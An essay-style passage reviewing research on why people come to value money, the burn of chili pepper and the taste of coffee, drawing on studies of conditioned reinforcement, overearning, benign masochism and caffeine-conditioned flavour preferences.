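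Stephen Lea and Paul Webley, psychologists at the University of Exeter, thought the desire for money posed a problem for biology. Most strong human motives, such as hunger or the urge to look after one's children, help people to survive or reproduce and have clear counterparts in related animals. The desire for money has no such direct benefit and no obvious counterpart, but it can be very strong. In a 1953 experiment they describe, patients asked to hang from a gymnasium bar for as long as they could lasted about 45 seconds. With strong urging, and in some cases hypnosis, they lasted about 75. When the experimenter held out a five-dollar bill and promised it to anyone who beat their own record, they lasted an average of 110 seconds.

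In one of the 23 replies that the journal printed with the article, Adrian Furnham, a psychologist who studies attitudes to money, doubted that money is such a powerful incentive. He argued that money at work does more to prevent dissatisfaction than to motivate people, and that people care more about how their pay compares with other people's than about the amount. Hanging from a bar for two minutes is very different from working at a career, but people also sell their kidneys for money. One survey found more than 300 sellers in a single Indian city. They may have wanted the money so much only because they badly needed what it would buy, so the strength of their desire does not show whether they valued money as a means or as an end.

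### Freedom from any one need

Skinner argued that money is a generalised reinforcer, linked to many others, so its power should not depend on whether a person lacks any one of the things it buys. Suppose an animal is hungry half the time and, independently, thirsty half the time. A token that buys only food is useful half the time, but one that buys either food or water is useful three quarters of the time, because the animal is free of both needs only a quarter of the time. With five such needs, a token that buys all five is useless only one time in 32.

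A person who worked out each morning what a coin could buy would want coins almost every day, even without valuing them for their own sake. So when a well-fed person still wants money, that is not evidence that money has become an end in itself. Skinner's account also predicts this behaviour, but attributes it to past pairings with other reinforcers, which make the coin reinforcing without any calculation by the person.

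Lea and Webley thought the evidence for Skinner's account was much weaker than psychologists usually assumed. Almost all the animal experiments had paired a token with a single reward, and the animals' interest in the token rose and fell with their appetite for that reward. Researchers had found it very difficult to link a token with more than one reward. Tan and Hackenberg have since answered part of this objection with pigeons that used one kind of token to get both food and water. A harder test would be whether a pigeon that was neither hungry nor thirsty still worked for the token.

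The evidence from people has a different weakness. In a token economy, people such as patients on a hospital ward earn tokens for particular behaviour and exchange them for goods or privileges. These schemes can work very well, but Lea and Webley point out that this may be because the participants already know what money is. If so, the schemes cannot explain how money got its value.

One human experiment suggests that the appeal of money does depend on a person's current needs. In another of the replies, Arthur Markman and colleagues describe a study of German students who smoked and had just sat through a long lecture without a cigarette. The researchers gave them all coffee, which increases the urge to smoke, but let only half of them smoke. They then sold the students raffle tickets for 25 pfennigs each. Some students could win three cartons of cigarettes, and others about the same value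 in cash. The draw was a week away, so neither prize could relieve anyone's current craving.

Students who craved a cigarette were slightly more likely than the others to buy tickets for the cigarettes. They rarely bought tickets for the cash, although students who had just smoked bought them fairly often. If the appeal of money were independent of any one need, craving a cigarette should not have affected demand for the cash. The result also doesn't fit careful planning, because a planner would have seen that the cash could buy cigarettes. Markman and colleagues conclude that people with a strong craving treat money as a specific thing irrelevant to what they want, and forget how many uses it has.

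### The miser

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill used money as an example of a means that becomes an end. He thought money was originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, and that people at first want it only for what it buys. After long associating it with those things, some people come to want it for itself. His evidence was that the desire to have money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and may keep growing while desires for the things it buys fade.

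The German sociologist Georg Simmel gave a similar account in *The Philosophy of Money* (1900), but put more emphasis on money's many uses. As Lea and Webley summarise it, money is normally a means to other ends, but people come to desire it for its own sake because they can exchange it for an unlimited range of things. For Simmel's miser, everything else matters only as a way to get money. Simmel thought it was a mistake to explain the miser's pleasure and sense of power by what the money could buy.

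Mill was describing something close to a devaluation test. If a miser has lost interest in food, clothes and travel but still wants money as much as ever, the desire cannot depend on those things. A miser also makes elaborate plans to save. He goes decades without spending, which should be long enough for any merely stored value to fade. Such a miser would be a good example of a conditioned reinforcer that had become an end in itself.

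However, it is hard to be sure that such a person exists. An old man who no longer cares for restaurants may still dread being poor, and may like knowing that his relatives hope to inherit. The philosophers Don Ross and David Spurrett, in a reply to Lea and Webley, define true miserliness as hoarding money just to have it, rather than for status or security. They think it is extremely rare, and note that Lea and Webley give no figures for how common it is. In their response, Lea and Webley agree that misers are unusual and add that most people save less than they intend to. Mill and Simmel may therefore have described a desire for money as an end without showing that many people have it.

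### Money as a tool and money as a "drug"

Lea and Webley divided the possible biological explanations for ordinary people's interest in money into two kinds. According to one kind, tool theory, people want money only because they can exchange it for other things, and only to the extent that they can. The recent invention of money is then no more puzzling than that of newspapers. Animals have always benefited from information about their surroundings, and newspapers are a new way to get it.

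The other explanation is the drug theory. Lea and Webley use "drug" to mean anything that motivates people by imitating a biologically useful reward without providing its benefit. They do not mean that money is a chemical or that everyone who likes it is an addict. They extend the idea from nicotine, which acts directly on the brain, to saccharin, which acts on the tongue, and then to fiction, which can make a reader cry although nobody has died. Fiction's effect depends on what the reader understands, and they think money works the same way.

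Lea and Webley suggest that money imitates two older rewards. One is trade, which natural selection may have made enjoyable because exchanging favours with people outside the family would have helped early humans. Money can give a feeling of successful trade even when there is nothing worth buying. The other is playing with small objects, which children do before they know what coins are for. Lea and Webley regard this as the most speculative part of their argument. In his reply, the psychiatrist George Ainslie asked what trade or play has to do with several of the oddities they wanted to explain.

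Children tend to overestimate the size of coins compared with similar objects. In 1981 Lea found that people in Britain remembered coins as larger under their old pre-decimal names than under their decimal names, although the coins were identical. By then, a decade of inflation had reduced what the coins could buy. These results suggest that a coin's value affects how people see or remember it. They do not show that anyone wants the coin for its own sake, since people might also remember a valuable tool as bigger than it is.

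People also pay too much attention to the number printed on money, which economists call money illusion. If a worker's pay rises by 3 per cent while prices rise by 5 per cent, the worker can buy about 2 per cent less but may still be pleased with the rise. Lea and Webley take this as evidence that money's attraction has become partly independent of what it can do. But the research they cite also offers a more ordinary explanation, that people try to keep both the printed amount and its buying power in mind and do it badly because the printed amount is much easier to work with.

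People also resist new forms of money. When Britain replaced the one-pound note with a coin in 1983, the press was absurdly hostile, and an experiment found that people spent the coins more quickly than the notes. Americans largely rejected a dollar coin introduced in 1979. Lea and Webley conclude that people become attached to the objects themselves. They also mention contrary evidence, including the rapid success of credit and debit cards and a study that attributes the dollar coin's failure to purely practical causes.

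The collapse of a currency is about the closest thing in history to an extinction test, because the notes look the same and have long led to food and clothes, but no longer buy anything. Lea and Webley accept that people then lose interest very quickly. Paul Romanowich, Edmund Fantino and Stephanie Stolarz-Fantino illustrated their reply with a photograph of a German woman using banknotes as kindling in 1923. Value learned from past exchanges should fade gradually, so the speed of the change suggests that people understood what the notes were for and saw that they no longer worked.

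Lea and Webley answer that people in such countries lose interest in one currency but not in money, and look for dollars when their own currency fails. That is true, but the tool theory also predicts it, because dollars still buy things. Better evidence of an attachment to money itself is that some people keep a few worthless foreign or outdated coins. This attachment is weak compared with what the theory has to explain, and Lea and Webley themselves call it a marginal effect.

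Lea and Webley put more weight on the awkwardness of giving cash as a present. Young adults in Britain felt it was wrong to give their mothers money but found a book token much more acceptable. If presents were only meant to be useful, cash should be better than a book token, since a mother could spend it on books or anything else. Lea and Webley argue that handing over money turns a gift into a payment, and that money must therefore be more than a neutral tool.

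The psychologist David Booth replied that a gift of cash suggests a lack of empathy, because the giver has not worked out what the recipient would like. Markman and colleagues add that people object to money in close relationships because they recognise it as a tool of the market and want to keep the market out. Customs also vary, and in Ghana a gift of money can show respect. In any case, reluctance to give money as a present does not obviously show a strong desire for money.

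The drug theory also covers too much. Lea and Webley classify Skinner's account as a drug theory because it attributes money's attraction to association alone, not to any understanding of what money does. Giorgio Ascoli and Kevin McCabe suggest in their reply that the "drug" side of money may come from the brain system that stores values, and the "tool" side from the system that plans. If so, a rat that presses a lever for a light also has a drug-like desire. Showing that people have such a desire for money would not be enough to show that money had become an end for them.

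### Uses that are easy to miss

Siegfried Dewitte, a marketing researcher, argued in his reply that people value money because it protects them from depending on others. In hard times, the rich can refuse work that the poor have to take. A person might then reasonably want more money than they will ever spend, since it protects them even if unspent, much as a homeowner wants insurance but hopes never to claim on it.

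Simon Kemp and Randolph Grace, psychologists at the University of Canterbury, used an old experiment to explain how such a desire could outlast the danger. Dogs that had learned to jump over a hurdle to avoid an electric shock kept jumping long after the experimenters had turned the shocks off. A dog that always jumps in time never finds out that the shocks have stopped. Someone who works long hours from fear of poverty may be in the same position, because while they keep working they never learn whether they could safely stop. From outside, this would look like a love of money for its own sake, even though the person would still be using money to avoid poverty, which may no longer be a threat.

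People may also use money to gain status. The anthropologist Paul Jorion gave the example of a couple who buy an expensive television because their neighbours have a slightly cheaper one, and who enjoy the neighbours' envy more than the picture. Kevin Kniffin, also an anthropologist, pointed to research showing that in firms where people work closely together, the best workers earn less than their output seems to justify and the weakest earn more. One explanation is that the best workers accept lower pay in return for being at the top of the group, which would mean that people can trade money for status directly. A desire for status would also explain why a footballer who already earns millions might be upset that a teammate earns more.

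Lea and Webley replied that status, power and independence are all strong motives but are only indirectly connected with money, and that trade is a more natural starting point. This is not a very strong answer, because money can be useful for getting status without resembling it, and people can learn that connection just as they learn that money buys food. The more serious problem is that defenders of the tool theory can always save it by adding new uses. Lea and Webley concede in the article that a sufficiently sophisticated version of either theory could almost certainly cover everything.

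To test whether people want money for itself, we can first name a use for it and then see what happens to the desire when that use is gone. If people want a large fortune for status, they should want it much less when nobody can ever know about it. If they want it for security, a guaranteed income for life should make them work less hard for more money. Someone who still wanted the fortune after both changes would be much better evidence for Mill and Simmel's view than someone who has a lot of money and keeps earning.

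### Air miles and worthless points

Kemp and Grace proposed a test that does not depend on misers. Air miles resemble money, but people can spend them on far fewer things, so as a tool they should be worth less than the same value in cash. In a British survey, people were willing to pay about £23 for 100 air miles that were apparently worth between £7 and £12. In New Zealand, the typical respondent would pay NZ$50 for 1,000 points that were worth about NZ$12.50 at the price of a cheap ticket. Members of frequent-flyer schemes offered more than non-members.

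Kemp and Grace think this supports the drug theory, but caution that nobody has tested the idea rigorously. The respondents may not have known what the miles were worth, since airlines do not make it easy to work out. Members may also have offered more because they fly more and have more use for the miles.

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by inventing a currency. In *Medium maximization* (2003), Hsee, Zhang and colleagues studied the effect of a "medium", such as points or money, that people receive right after their effort and can exchange for what they want. In one experiment, students chose between six minutes' work for a gallon of vanilla ice cream and seven minutes' work for a gallon of pistachio. About three quarters chose the shorter job for vanilla, according to AcaWiki's summary of the paper.

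A second group had the same choice of jobs and ice cream, but with points added. The six-minute job earned 60 points and the seven-minute job earned 100. Students could exchange 50 to 99 points for vanilla or 100 points for pistachio. Now more than half chose the longer job and took the pistachio, even though the points had no other use.

| | Six-minute job | Seven-minute job |
|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | Vanilla | Pistachio |
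| Points | 60 | 100 |
| Points per minute | 10 | About 14 |
| Choice without points | About three quarters | About one quarter |
| Choice with points | Fewer than half | More than half |

The longer job is more work for a flavour of ice cream that most people like less, but the points make it look much better paid. Hsee and colleagues call this an illusion of advantage. They also describe other experiments in which a medium made an uncertain reward look certain.

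This result can be explained without assuming that the students wanted points. They had known about the points for a few minutes at most, which is very little time to acquire a desire, and nobody gave up ice cream to keep them. They more likely used a rule of thumb such as "take the option that pays more", which works well with ordinary money because a larger amount nearly always buys something at least as good. Some may also have assumed that pistachio was the better ice cream because it required more points. The experiment shows that a medium can distort people's choices even when they don't value it for itself.

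### More chocolate than anyone could eat

Hsee later studied whether people go on earning when they already have enough. This is hard to establish outside the laboratory, because someone who seems to have plenty of money may be saving for retirement or for their children. In *Overearning*, Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013) removed these reasons to save. Participants listened to pleasant piano music and could press a key to interrupt it with a short, unpleasant noise. After enough noises, they earned a chocolate. Afterwards they could eat as many of their chocolates as they liked, but they knew from the start that they could not take any away.

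High earners got a chocolate for every 20 noises, and low earners got one for every 120. The high earners predicted that they could eat 3.75 chocolates on average. HuffPost reports that they earned 10.74 and ate 4.26, leaving about six of every ten uneaten. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why You’re Working Too Hard* (2013), the low earners earned only 2.5 on average, fewer than they had predicted they could eat.

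If everyone had aimed for 3.75 chocolates, the low earners would have needed six times as many noises as the high earners. Instead, both groups put up with the noise for roughly the same time. Multiplying the average number of chocolates by the number of noises needed to earn each one gives a rough idea of the difference between the groups.

| | High earners | Low earners |
|---|---|---|
| Noises per chocolate | 20 | 120 |
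| Noises needed for 3.75 chocolates | 75 | 450 |
| Chocolates earned | 10.74 | 2.5 |
| Noises that paid for them | About 215 | About 300 |

Hsee and colleagues conclude that people work until they feel tired rather than until they have enough. They call this mindless accumulation. On this reading, the high earners ended up with eleven chocolates because they worked until they were tired, regardless of how well the work paid, and not because they especially wanted that many. The same rule left the low earners with too few.

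A second experiment supports this, since people who really want to accumulate should still do so after being asked how much they want. Participants earned jokes, which then appeared on a screen over a fixed three minutes, so anyone who earned too many had too little time to read each one. The best number was about 6.6, which allows 27 seconds for each joke. Participants who started work straight away earned 11.3 on average, leaving 16 seconds for each. Those first asked how many jokes they wanted earned only 6.9 and said afterwards that they were happier. *Overearning* also reports that preventing people from earning too much made them happier.

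The question about jokes worked, but the high earners in the chocolate experiment had also thought about numbers beforehand and still earned almost three times what they expected to eat. Perhaps predicting how much one can eat is different from deciding how much to earn, and people need a definite target to break the habit of continuing to earn. If not, the rule of thumb must be fairly hard to override, since people followed it with the right answer already in mind.

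Andy Lattal, a behaviour analyst at West Virginia University, rejected this interpretation in *Overearning?*, a post for the consultancy Aubrey Daniels. Lattal argued that people do more of whatever reinforces them, so if the students kept pressing the key, something about the task was probably reinforcing, perhaps the persistence or the growing pile of chocolates. The researchers never found out which part of the procedure kept people going, and in Lattal's view they showed only that students earned more chocolates than they ate.

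This is a reasonable objection to the word "mindless", and it would explain why the two groups did similar amounts of work for such different pay. But if the growing pile had kept people working, the high earners should have had more reason to continue, because their pile grew six times as fast. People in a laboratory also have little else to do, and some may have pressed the key because they thought the researchers expected it. The joke experiment is harder for Lattal to explain, since asking one question would not obviously make the task less reinforcing.

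The experiment used chocolate and jokes rather than money, and participants did not have to learn to like either one during it. The results therefore concern how people decide when to stop earning, not how a token becomes attractive. Working until tired would also do less harm with money than with chocolate, because money can be saved and the participants had to leave their chocolates behind. Chicago Booth Review quotes Hsee as saying only that the findings may apply to real life, and reports that he hoped other researchers would test them outside the laboratory.

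### What brain scans can add

Researchers have mostly found that the brain treats money much like food or sex, which might not be expected if people valued money only for what it buys. The neuroscientist Harold Mouras reviewed the early evidence in his reply to Lea and Webley. In a 2001 experiment, people played a game of chance in a scanner, and the prospect and receipt of money activated areas that overlap with those activated by cocaine in addicted people. One of them was the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain. In another study that year, with only eight volunteers, this region became more active the more money they expected to win.

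*Processing of primary and secondary rewards* (Sescousse, Caldú and colleagues, 2013) is a much larger comparison, a meta-analysis of 87 imaging studies of people receiving money, food or erotic pictures. All three rewards activated a shared network that included the area around the nucleus accumbens and a region behind the middle of the forehead. However, money produced more activity at the very front of the orbitofrontal cortex, while food and erotic pictures produced more in the anterior insula, a region involved in sensing the state of the body.

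These results suggest that money engages some of the same parts of the brain as real rewards, and isn't interesting only as an idea. A learning account would predict this, since a signal for food comes to trigger a burst of dopamine after enough pairings with food, and money has been paired many times with the things it buys.

In a 2004 study, the offer of an immediate reward activated brain regions associated with immediate pleasure. The reward was a voucher for an online bookshop, so participants would have to wait days for anything they could use. Lea and Webley take this as evidence against the tool theory, arguing that it implies the voucher should have counted as a delayed reward. But under the temporal-difference rule, a signal has value as soon as it arrives, however long the reward takes to follow. A brain that followed this rule would respond to the voucher at once, whether or not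 the person cared about vouchers for their own sake.

Shared activity is weak evidence for other reasons too. Each point in a scan combines the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, so money and food could activate different cells in the same place. The same region may also have several functions. Ross and Spurrett note that researchers have found a general ability to predict how rewarding things will be, but not the part of the brain devoted to trade that Lea and Webley's theory would suggest. That general ability would be active in a person who wanted money only to buy lunch.

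Experimenters could learn more from a brain scan by changing what the money can buy. For example, they could give people vouchers for a single restaurant, let them eat there until they were full, and then measure how their brains responded to winning another voucher. If the response fell at once, that would suggest that people were working out what the voucher was good for. If it stayed the same, the voucher would have at least a stored value, but testing whether that value lasted would take many more wins while people had nothing worth buying.

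Even a strong and lasting response to money might reflect a desire for something else. Ross and Spurrett think that problem gamblers are addicts in the ordinary sense, with the brain activity typical of addiction, but that they do not appear to value money for itself. They want money so that they can keep gambling.

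## Chili pepper and coffee

Money has so many uses that it is hard to show that anyone wants it for itself, but people who like spicy food seem to like the burn, which they can't exchange for anything. They also had to get over disliking it, since a child's first taste of chili hurts. A rat that learns to press a lever for a light, by comparison, starts out indifferent to the light.

Coffee, like chili pepper, is unpleasant at first, because people dislike bitter tastes from birth. But coffee contains the drug caffeine, which researchers can add to a drink or leave out. This makes it much easier to find out what reward leads people to like coffee.

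### Why chili burns

The burn of chili is a kind of pain, not a taste. Capsaicin, a chemical in chili peppers, activates TRPV1, a protein on nerve endings in the mouth and nose. *Spicy Personality* (Uçuk and Spence, 2026), a review of research on who likes spicy food, attributes the burning and stinging to this protein. TRPV1 also responds to dangerous heat, and a 1997 paper in *Nature*, cited in The Scientist's *Why Do Some People Like Spicy Food?*, describes it as a heat-activated channel in the pain pathway. The nerves therefore react to a chili much as they do to scalding soup, although the chili in an ordinary meal does no damage.

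Animals have good reason to avoid anything that feels like a burn, yet Uçuk and Spence cite an estimate that one person in four eats hot peppers every day. This would be less puzzling if people ate chili in spite of the burn, as they swallow bitter medicine, but then they would welcome a chili that tasted the same and didn't hurt.

### A liking that begins in childhood

Paul Rozin, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Deborah Schiller concluded in *The nature and acquisition of a preference for chili pepper by humans* (1980) that people come to like the burn itself. They used interviews, observations and taste tests in Mexico and the United States. In Mexico, Rozin worked in a village of about 1,500 people in Oaxaca, where virtually everyone over the age of 5 or 6 liked the burn, according to a passage quoted in Improbable Research's *Some chimps like it [spiced crackers]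 hot* (2010). In a later WNYC interview, *How Do We Grow To Like The Foods We Once Hated?*, he said that the liking starts at about 4 or 5. If nearly a whole village comes to like the burn within a few years of childhood, the liking can hardly depend on an unusual personality or tongue.

Rozin and Schiller found that people who like chili still feel its irritation. In taste tests, these people tried crackers containing more and more chili extract, and many most enjoyed the level just below the one they found unpleasant or refused to try. This abrupt drop in enjoyment is odd compared with the response to sweetness. As a drink gets sweeter, most people's enjoyment rises to a peak and then declines gradually.

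Researchers still disagree about how much desensitisation matters. Uçuk and Spence say that repeated exposure often makes people accept chili by desensitising them, and they cite work in which regular eaters rated the same amount of capsaicin as less intense than other people did. People who feel the burn less will need more chili to reach a given level of pain. Desensitisation would explain why they tolerate chili, but not why they keep adding it until it nearly hurts too much.

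### Village dogs, laboratory rats and two chimpanzees

The dogs and pigs in the Mexican village ate chili every day in the villagers' leftovers, but Rozin saw no sign that any of them preferred it. He and other colleagues had also tried to teach laboratory rats to like chili in the 1970s, and had largely failed.

Rats can learn food preferences from each other, though. In *Enduring social enhancement of rats' preferences for the palatable and the piquant*, Galef put rats with companions that had just eaten one of two diets, which rats normally like about equally. After eight half-hour meetings, the rats preferred their companion's diet, and the preference lasted for more than a month. Exposure to the diet without a companion was not enough to produce this effect. As the title indicates, Galef also found a social effect with piquant food, although a rat may come to dislike hot food less without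 choosing it over plain food.

Rozin had more success with chimpanzees. He and Keith Kennel, a chimpanzee specialist, studied two domesticated chimpanzees at the University of Pennsylvania, whose caretaker offered them increasingly hot crackers. The chimpanzees gradually came to prefer the hot crackers to plain ones. Improbable Research reports that the preference lasted for months and extended to a different kind of hot cracker, which suggests that the chimpanzees liked the heat and not just a familiar snack. Rozin and Kennel also reported that a few American pets came to like hot food.

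Two chimpanzees and some pets are not much evidence, but their exposure to chili differed from the village dogs' in ways that might matter. A familiar person fed them by hand, whereas the dogs found their food in the rubbish. The chimpanzees' crackers also got hotter in small steps, but nobody has shown which of these differences mattered.

A person's example may not be enough on its own. In *Responses to novel foods in captive chimpanzees*, researchers offered eight adult chimpanzees 16 foods they had never tasted. A person then ate each food in front of the chimpanzee and offered it again. Neither the demonstration nor familiarity with the person affected the chimpanzees' responses. But the experiment tested whether chimpanzees would accept a strange food after a single demonstration, not whether they could learn to enjoy a painful one over months of being fed by a caretaker.

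### How pain could become pleasant

Gradually increasing exposure to chili seemed to Rozin and Schiller to be enough for people to develop a preference for it. Repetition alone can make people like something slightly more. In *Effect of Caffeine on the Acceptability of Novel-Flavoured Drinks* (Smith, Christopher and Sutherland, 2021), 96 volunteers drank a fruit juice on five mornings, and their average rating of it rose from about 48 to 55 out of 100. A similar effect might help a child get used to chili, but a seven-point rise is much smaller than a change from pain to pleasure. The village animals were exposed to chili for years without coming to enjoy it. Exposure may be enough for people only because it always comes with other things, such as a meal and a family.

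Chili might gain value from the tortillas and beans it comes with, or from the feeling of being full. It also makes bland food more interesting. People come to like flavours that accompany something they already enjoy. Zellner, Rozin and colleagues (1983), in *Conditioned enhancement of human's liking for flavor by pairing with sweetness*, gave people 24 small drinks of one flavour with sugar and 24 of another flavour without it. In three experiments, people came to like the sweetened flavour more relative to the other. In the final test they tasted both flavours with and without sugar, so the researchers could check whether they had come to like the flavour itself. But the village dogs ate the same food with the same chili, and presumably felt just as full.

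Social influence fits the pattern better. In the WNYC interview, Rozin said that whether people like chili probably has to do with how much others have pressured or taught them to eat it. Uçuk and Spence describe a comparison in which people in Thailand wanted spicy food more and ate it more often than people in Japan. Children who see everyone around them enjoying chili have a reason to try it and evidence that it is safe. But if approval were the only reward, people would have little reason to add hot sauce when eating alone. More likely, other people get a child to eat enough chili for some further change to happen.

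Rozin and Schiller suggested that people may come to enjoy the sensation of chili because they realise it is harmless, even though it sets off an inborn warning system. They compared eating chili to riding a roller coaster or getting into a very hot bath. Rozin later called this "benign masochism", the enjoyment of something that the body wrongly treats as a threat. On this account, the initial dislike is necessary, because without a false alarm to master, chili would be like any other seasoning.

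Rozin and his colleagues later asked 243 students and 147 online participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they liked 29 experiences that are usually unpleasant at first. Spicy food scored 55 on average, slightly less than thrill rides and more than sad music. People who liked the burn also tended to like the sweating and watering eyes that came with it. Benign masochism predicts this, since those reactions are the body's defences against the supposed threat. Tolerating the burn only for the sake of the flavour would not explain why people enjoy their eyes watering.

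The researchers also asked some of the online participants whether their favourite level of an experience was the most extreme they could put up with. Eighty-two per cent of those who strongly liked roller coasters said yes. At least half of those who strongly liked spicy food said the same about the burn, but only 29 per cent of those who strongly liked painful massages did. Nobody seems to enjoy nausea, perhaps because people can't easily be sure it is harmless.

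These self-reports do not show that the thought of being safe causes the pleasure. PsyPost's *The paradox of pleasure in pain* describes a later study that linked a disposition to benign masochism with a preference for intense, negative experiences, but that preference is close to the definition of benign masochism. A better test would be to convince people who like chili that a particular sauce was injuring their mouths. If they enjoy the burn because they believe it is harmless, they should stop enjoying it, even if it feels the same.

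The chimpanzees fit this explanation poorly, because Rozin and his colleagues expected only humans to enjoy a false alarm. A five-year-old also may not think about mastering the body's reactions. A simpler learner could lose its fear through extinction as it discovered that the burn never leads to injury, but this would only make the burn neutral. Something else would have to make it pleasant, and for a young child or a chimpanzee, food and company seem at least as likely as a sense of mastery.

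Personality may explain more about who likes chili in places where eating it is optional, since it can explain very little in a village where almost everyone likes it. Uçuk and Spence report that Americans who say they seek out strong sensations tend to like spicy food more. But scores on a laboratory game designed to measure risk-taking had no direct connection with liking chili. Much of the research also relies on questionnaires given to students and other young adults.

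### Do spices prevent food poisoning?

All this assumes that the burn has little use. Jennifer Billing and Paul Sherman, biologists at Cornell University, argued that a taste for spices helps people survive because spices kill the microbes that spoil food. If they are right, people enjoy chili, like sugar and fat, because it was good for their ancestors.

In *Antimicrobial Functions of Spices*, Billing and Sherman (1998) analysed 4,578 recipes for meat dishes from 36 countries. They chose meat because it spoils quickly without a refrigerator. If spices protect people, cooks should use more of them in hot countries, where food spoils fastest, and especially favour the ones that work best against bacteria. Both predictions held. Recipes tended to contain more spices in warmer climates, across average temperatures from about 3°C in Norway to almost 28°C in Thailand.

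Billing and Sherman also estimated how many kinds of bacteria each country's cooking could kill or slow down. They listed the 30 species that laboratories had tested against the most spices, picked 30 recipes at random from each country, and counted how many of the species each recipe could inhibit with at least one of its spices. The number was higher in hotter countries. But the laboratory tests had used anything from 0.01 to 10 per cent spice. When tests disagreed and the one that found an effect had used more spice, Billing and Sherman counted the spice as effective. They also ignored how much of each spice a recipe called for, and they did not measure whether people who ate spicy food were healthier or had more children.

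Another problem is that countries are not independent. Scandinavian countries are all cold and share a history of cooking, so counting each as separate evidence exaggerates the connection between cold weather and plain food. To correct for this, Bromham, Skeels and colleagues (2021), in *There is little evidence that spicy food in hot countries is an adaptation*, analysed 33,750 recipes from 70 cuisines using methods from evolutionary biology that allow for shared ancestry and distance. Hot countries did have spicier food, but the pattern was no stronger than expected given that neighbouring and related cuisines resemble each other.

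Spicier cuisines came from places with more foodborne illness, but *Why do hot countries have spicy food?* reports that they also came from places with more deaths in car accidents, so the correlation with illness does not show that illness led people to use more spice. National income and life expectancy predicted spice use better than temperature or the risk of infection. Cooks in places with more infection did not use more vinegar or alcohol, which also kill germs, and foodborne illness did not seem to affect how much spice cooks put in meat dishes.

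This is much better evidence than the original comparison, and it leaves the germ-killing explanation with little support. Spices clearly do affect bacteria in a laboratory, and eating them may still have prevented some illnesses. Rozin's lecture slides, Insight Cruises' *Chili pepper and reversal of innate aversions*, list other possible benefits of chili, including vitamins and cooling through sweat. But sweet peppers supply vitamins without the burn, and Billing and Sherman found little support for the cooling theory in their data. The slides also list the possibility that chili is an accidental acquired taste.

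Even if spices did protect people, that would not explain how a child learns to like chili, because a child cannot notice the illnesses that chili prevented. The benefit could only have worked indirectly, by helping families who cooked with spices do better over generations, and each child would still have had to get used to the burn.

### Coffee with and without caffeine

The reward in coffee is probably caffeine, which researchers can give to some people and withhold from others. Rogers, Richardson and Elliman (1995), in *Overnight caffeine abstinence and negative reinforcement of preference for caffeine-containing drinks*, gave people an unfamiliar drink at breakfast after a night without caffeine. Some had 70 milligrams of caffeine with it, about as much as in a cup of coffee. Moderate caffeine users came to dislike the drink without caffeine relative to the one with it. They also felt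 less lively and cheerful after the night without caffeine, and caffeine improved their mood. People who normally had little caffeine showed neither effect.

People may learn to like the flavour of coffee because it comes with relief from caffeine withdrawal. This is negative reinforcement, in which a behaviour becomes more frequent because it removes something unpleasant. Yeomans, Spetch and Rogers (1998), in *Conditioned flavour preference negatively reinforced by caffeine in human volunteers*, tested the idea with 36 moderate caffeine users. At breakfast, half of them had caffeine in a fruit tea. Their liking for the tea rose over four days, while the others' liking for it fell. Two hours after breakfast, everyone had a fruit juice, again with or without caffeine.

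| Caffeine in the breakfast tea | Caffeine in the later juice | Liking for the juice over four days |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Rose |
| No | No | Fell |
| Yes | Yes | No significant change |
| Yes | No | No significant change |

Caffeine in the juice increased people's liking for it only if they had not already had caffeine that morning. This suggests that caffeine does not simply make people feel good, since a second dose should then have increased their liking too. *No evidence for latent learning of liking for flavours conditioned by caffeine* (Yeomans, Ripley and Lee, 2001) tested whether people who drank a caffeinated flavour when they did not need caffeine had learned a liking that would show up later. They showed no new liking for the flavour when they were tested without caffeine.

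Whether people show a learned liking for a drink's flavour also depends on their state when they taste it again. In another experiment, 32 moderate caffeine users had one flavour with caffeine on four days and a different flavour without it on four other days. They then rated both flavours twice, once after going without caffeine and once after having it. Their liking for the flavour paired with caffeine increased significantly only when they had gone without caffeine.

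This resembles a devaluation test, since a dose of caffeine makes more caffeine less useful. The rats in Burke and colleagues' experiment kept working for a signal after the food paired with it had made them ill, but these drinkers lost most of their special liking for the flavour when they did not need the drug. They may still have liked the flavour for itself, because real liking can also vary with need. People really do like bread, for example, even though it tastes better when they are hungry than when they are full.

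Not every study has found the caffeine effect. Smith and colleagues gave their volunteers 100 milligrams of caffeine or a placebo in the morning juice, and again in a fruit tea two hours later. The volunteers rated the juice with caffeine at 44 out of 100 and the juice without it at 62. People who consumed a lot of caffeine disliked the caffeinated drinks as much as people who consumed none. Smith and colleagues attributed the dislike to caffeine's bitter taste, which the juice did not hide. But the bitterness would not stop people from learning about the after-effects, and if they had learned, the gap between the two drinks should have narrowed over the week, which it did not.

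Researchers can avoid the bitterness of caffeine by using too little to taste. In *Caffeine increases sugar-sweetened beverage consumption in a free-living population*, researchers added a small amount to a lemon-flavoured soft drink that participants drank in their everyday lives. Trained tasters could not tell it from the version without caffeine, yet participants liked the caffeinated drink more and drank more of it. The after-effects of caffeine must therefore have caused the difference, whether by making people like the flavour more or by making them want another drink.

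Using data on more than 100,000 people in Britain, Cornelis and van Dam (2021) found in *Genetic determinants of liking and intake of coffee and other bitter foods* that genes affecting the body's response to caffeine were better predictors of liking the taste of coffee than genes for bitter taste were. They had expected the bitter-taste genes to matter most for people who drink coffee black, because milk and sugar hide the bitterness. Variants that speed up the breakdown of caffeine were associated with a greater liking for unsweetened coffee. Several of these variants were also associated with liking dark chocolate, which contains some caffeine, but not with liking bitter foods in general.

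In two American groups, people with a genetic variant that researchers associate with caffeine-induced anxiety were slightly more likely to say that they avoided coffee because it tasted bitter. They seem to have blamed the taste for the drug's effects. Cornelis and van Dam suggest that people who tolerate caffeine well learn to associate its bitterness with its pleasant effects. *Beyond Sensory Properties*, a review of plant compounds in food, reports that people who are genetically more sensitive to the bitterness of caffeine drink more coffee, while people more sensitive to the bitterness of quinine drink less. A strong bitter taste may help a drinker recognise the drug. However, people who tolerate caffeine also drink more coffee, so they may like the taste partly because they have drunk it so often.

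### Calories, sweetness and likings that last

Caffeine is an unusual reward, because most foods contain no drug. People may learn more generally to like flavours that come with calories, as rats do. In a typical experiment, a rat drinks one flavour while a tube puts sugar or starch directly into its stomach, and another flavour while the tube supplies only water. The rat comes to prefer the flavour that came with calories, although it never tasted the sugar or starch.

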